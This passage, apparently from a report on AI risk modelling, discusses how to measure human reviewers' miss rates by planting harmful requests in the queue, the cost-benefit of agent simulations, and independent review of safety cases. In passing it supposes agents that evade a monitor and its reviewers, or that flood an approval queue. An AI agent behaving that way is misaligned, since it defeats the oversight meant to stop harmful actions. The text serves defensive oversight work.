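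The simulation would reverse the choice only if it showed reviewers missing more than 55% of harmful requests, which could happen if they approve almost everything without reading it. But the company can measure the miss rate directly by slipping 200 harmful requests into the queue with the actions disabled. If reviewers miss 10 of them, the 95% interval for their miss rate is 2.4% to 9%. The planted requests should resemble the cases that get past the monitor, since an agent that evades the monitor may also be good at evading reviewers.

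The break-even rule from the nuclear examples gives the same ranking. If the company replaces its agent every six months, choosing correctly is worth about $167,000. If the timing model had a 40% chance beforehand of changing the decision, its expected gain was $67,000, while the tests and calculation cost perhaps $20,000. Suppose the simulation costs $200,000, has a 5% chance of changing the decision again, and would save $100,000 if it did. Its expected gain is $5,000, so it would have to inform 40 such decisions to repay its cost.

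A developer whose agent is used by hundreds of companies could reach forty, as could a group of companies that shares one simulation. The case for a dynamic model is also stronger when many agents can influence each other, because a formula with two times cannot represent agents that speed each other up. A simulation might show that these agents flood the approval queue, which would not appear in a test with one agent.

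### Who would review such a model?

Workshop participants favoured dividing the work, and some argued that developers should produce at least the basic risk models, while outside evaluators check, challenge or extend them with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not audit a developer after providing services to it. They give insurers and product-testing laboratories as examples of organisations with the right mix of skills. They also recommend building this independent capacity, so it does not yet exist on the scale they think necessary.

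Safety-case reviewers are another possible audience. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Jackson and colleagues see risk models as one source of that evidence. In the database example, the safety case might claim that staff can stop the agent before it does serious damage. The timing model would support or refute that claim, and the reviewer would look for the test records behind the model.

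Such a reviewer could check several things that a nuclear reviewer can't:

- whether a fresh set of runs, which the developer has not seen, gives the same speeds and failure rates;
- how long staff actually take to stop an agent, by holding unannounced drills;
- whether the tested version is the one in use;
- whether the conclusion holds for a longer period or a faster agent.

Published code also helps reviewers. Karim and colleagues combine six conditions with two levels of visibility, which would give twelve states, but they count ten. They have released their program and its rates, so a reviewer can see which combinations they left out. A reviewer can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. An error in an input is less worrying if a large change in that input barely affects the result.

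Getting access to the run records that these checks need will be harder than the mathematics, because the records may contain customers' data or instructions for an attack. Workshop participants proposed tiers of disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and parameters. They also suggested legal protection for developers who report a risk before they have fixed it, because developers otherwise have a reason to keep quiet.

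Outsiders can't confirm the estimated frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a risk model when the whole can't be validated, for instance by comparing its estimates with randomised trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. For an agent, the testable parts are its speed, the staff's response and the reviewers' error rate. How often the agent goes wrong in ordinary use will remain uncertain until there are enough incident records to count.

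The review also has to finish while the agent is still in use. Two versions of the company's agent would be retired before a twelve-month review of its simulation ended. A reviewer of the timing model would need 20 new runs, a few drills and simple arithmetic, and could repeat the work for each release.
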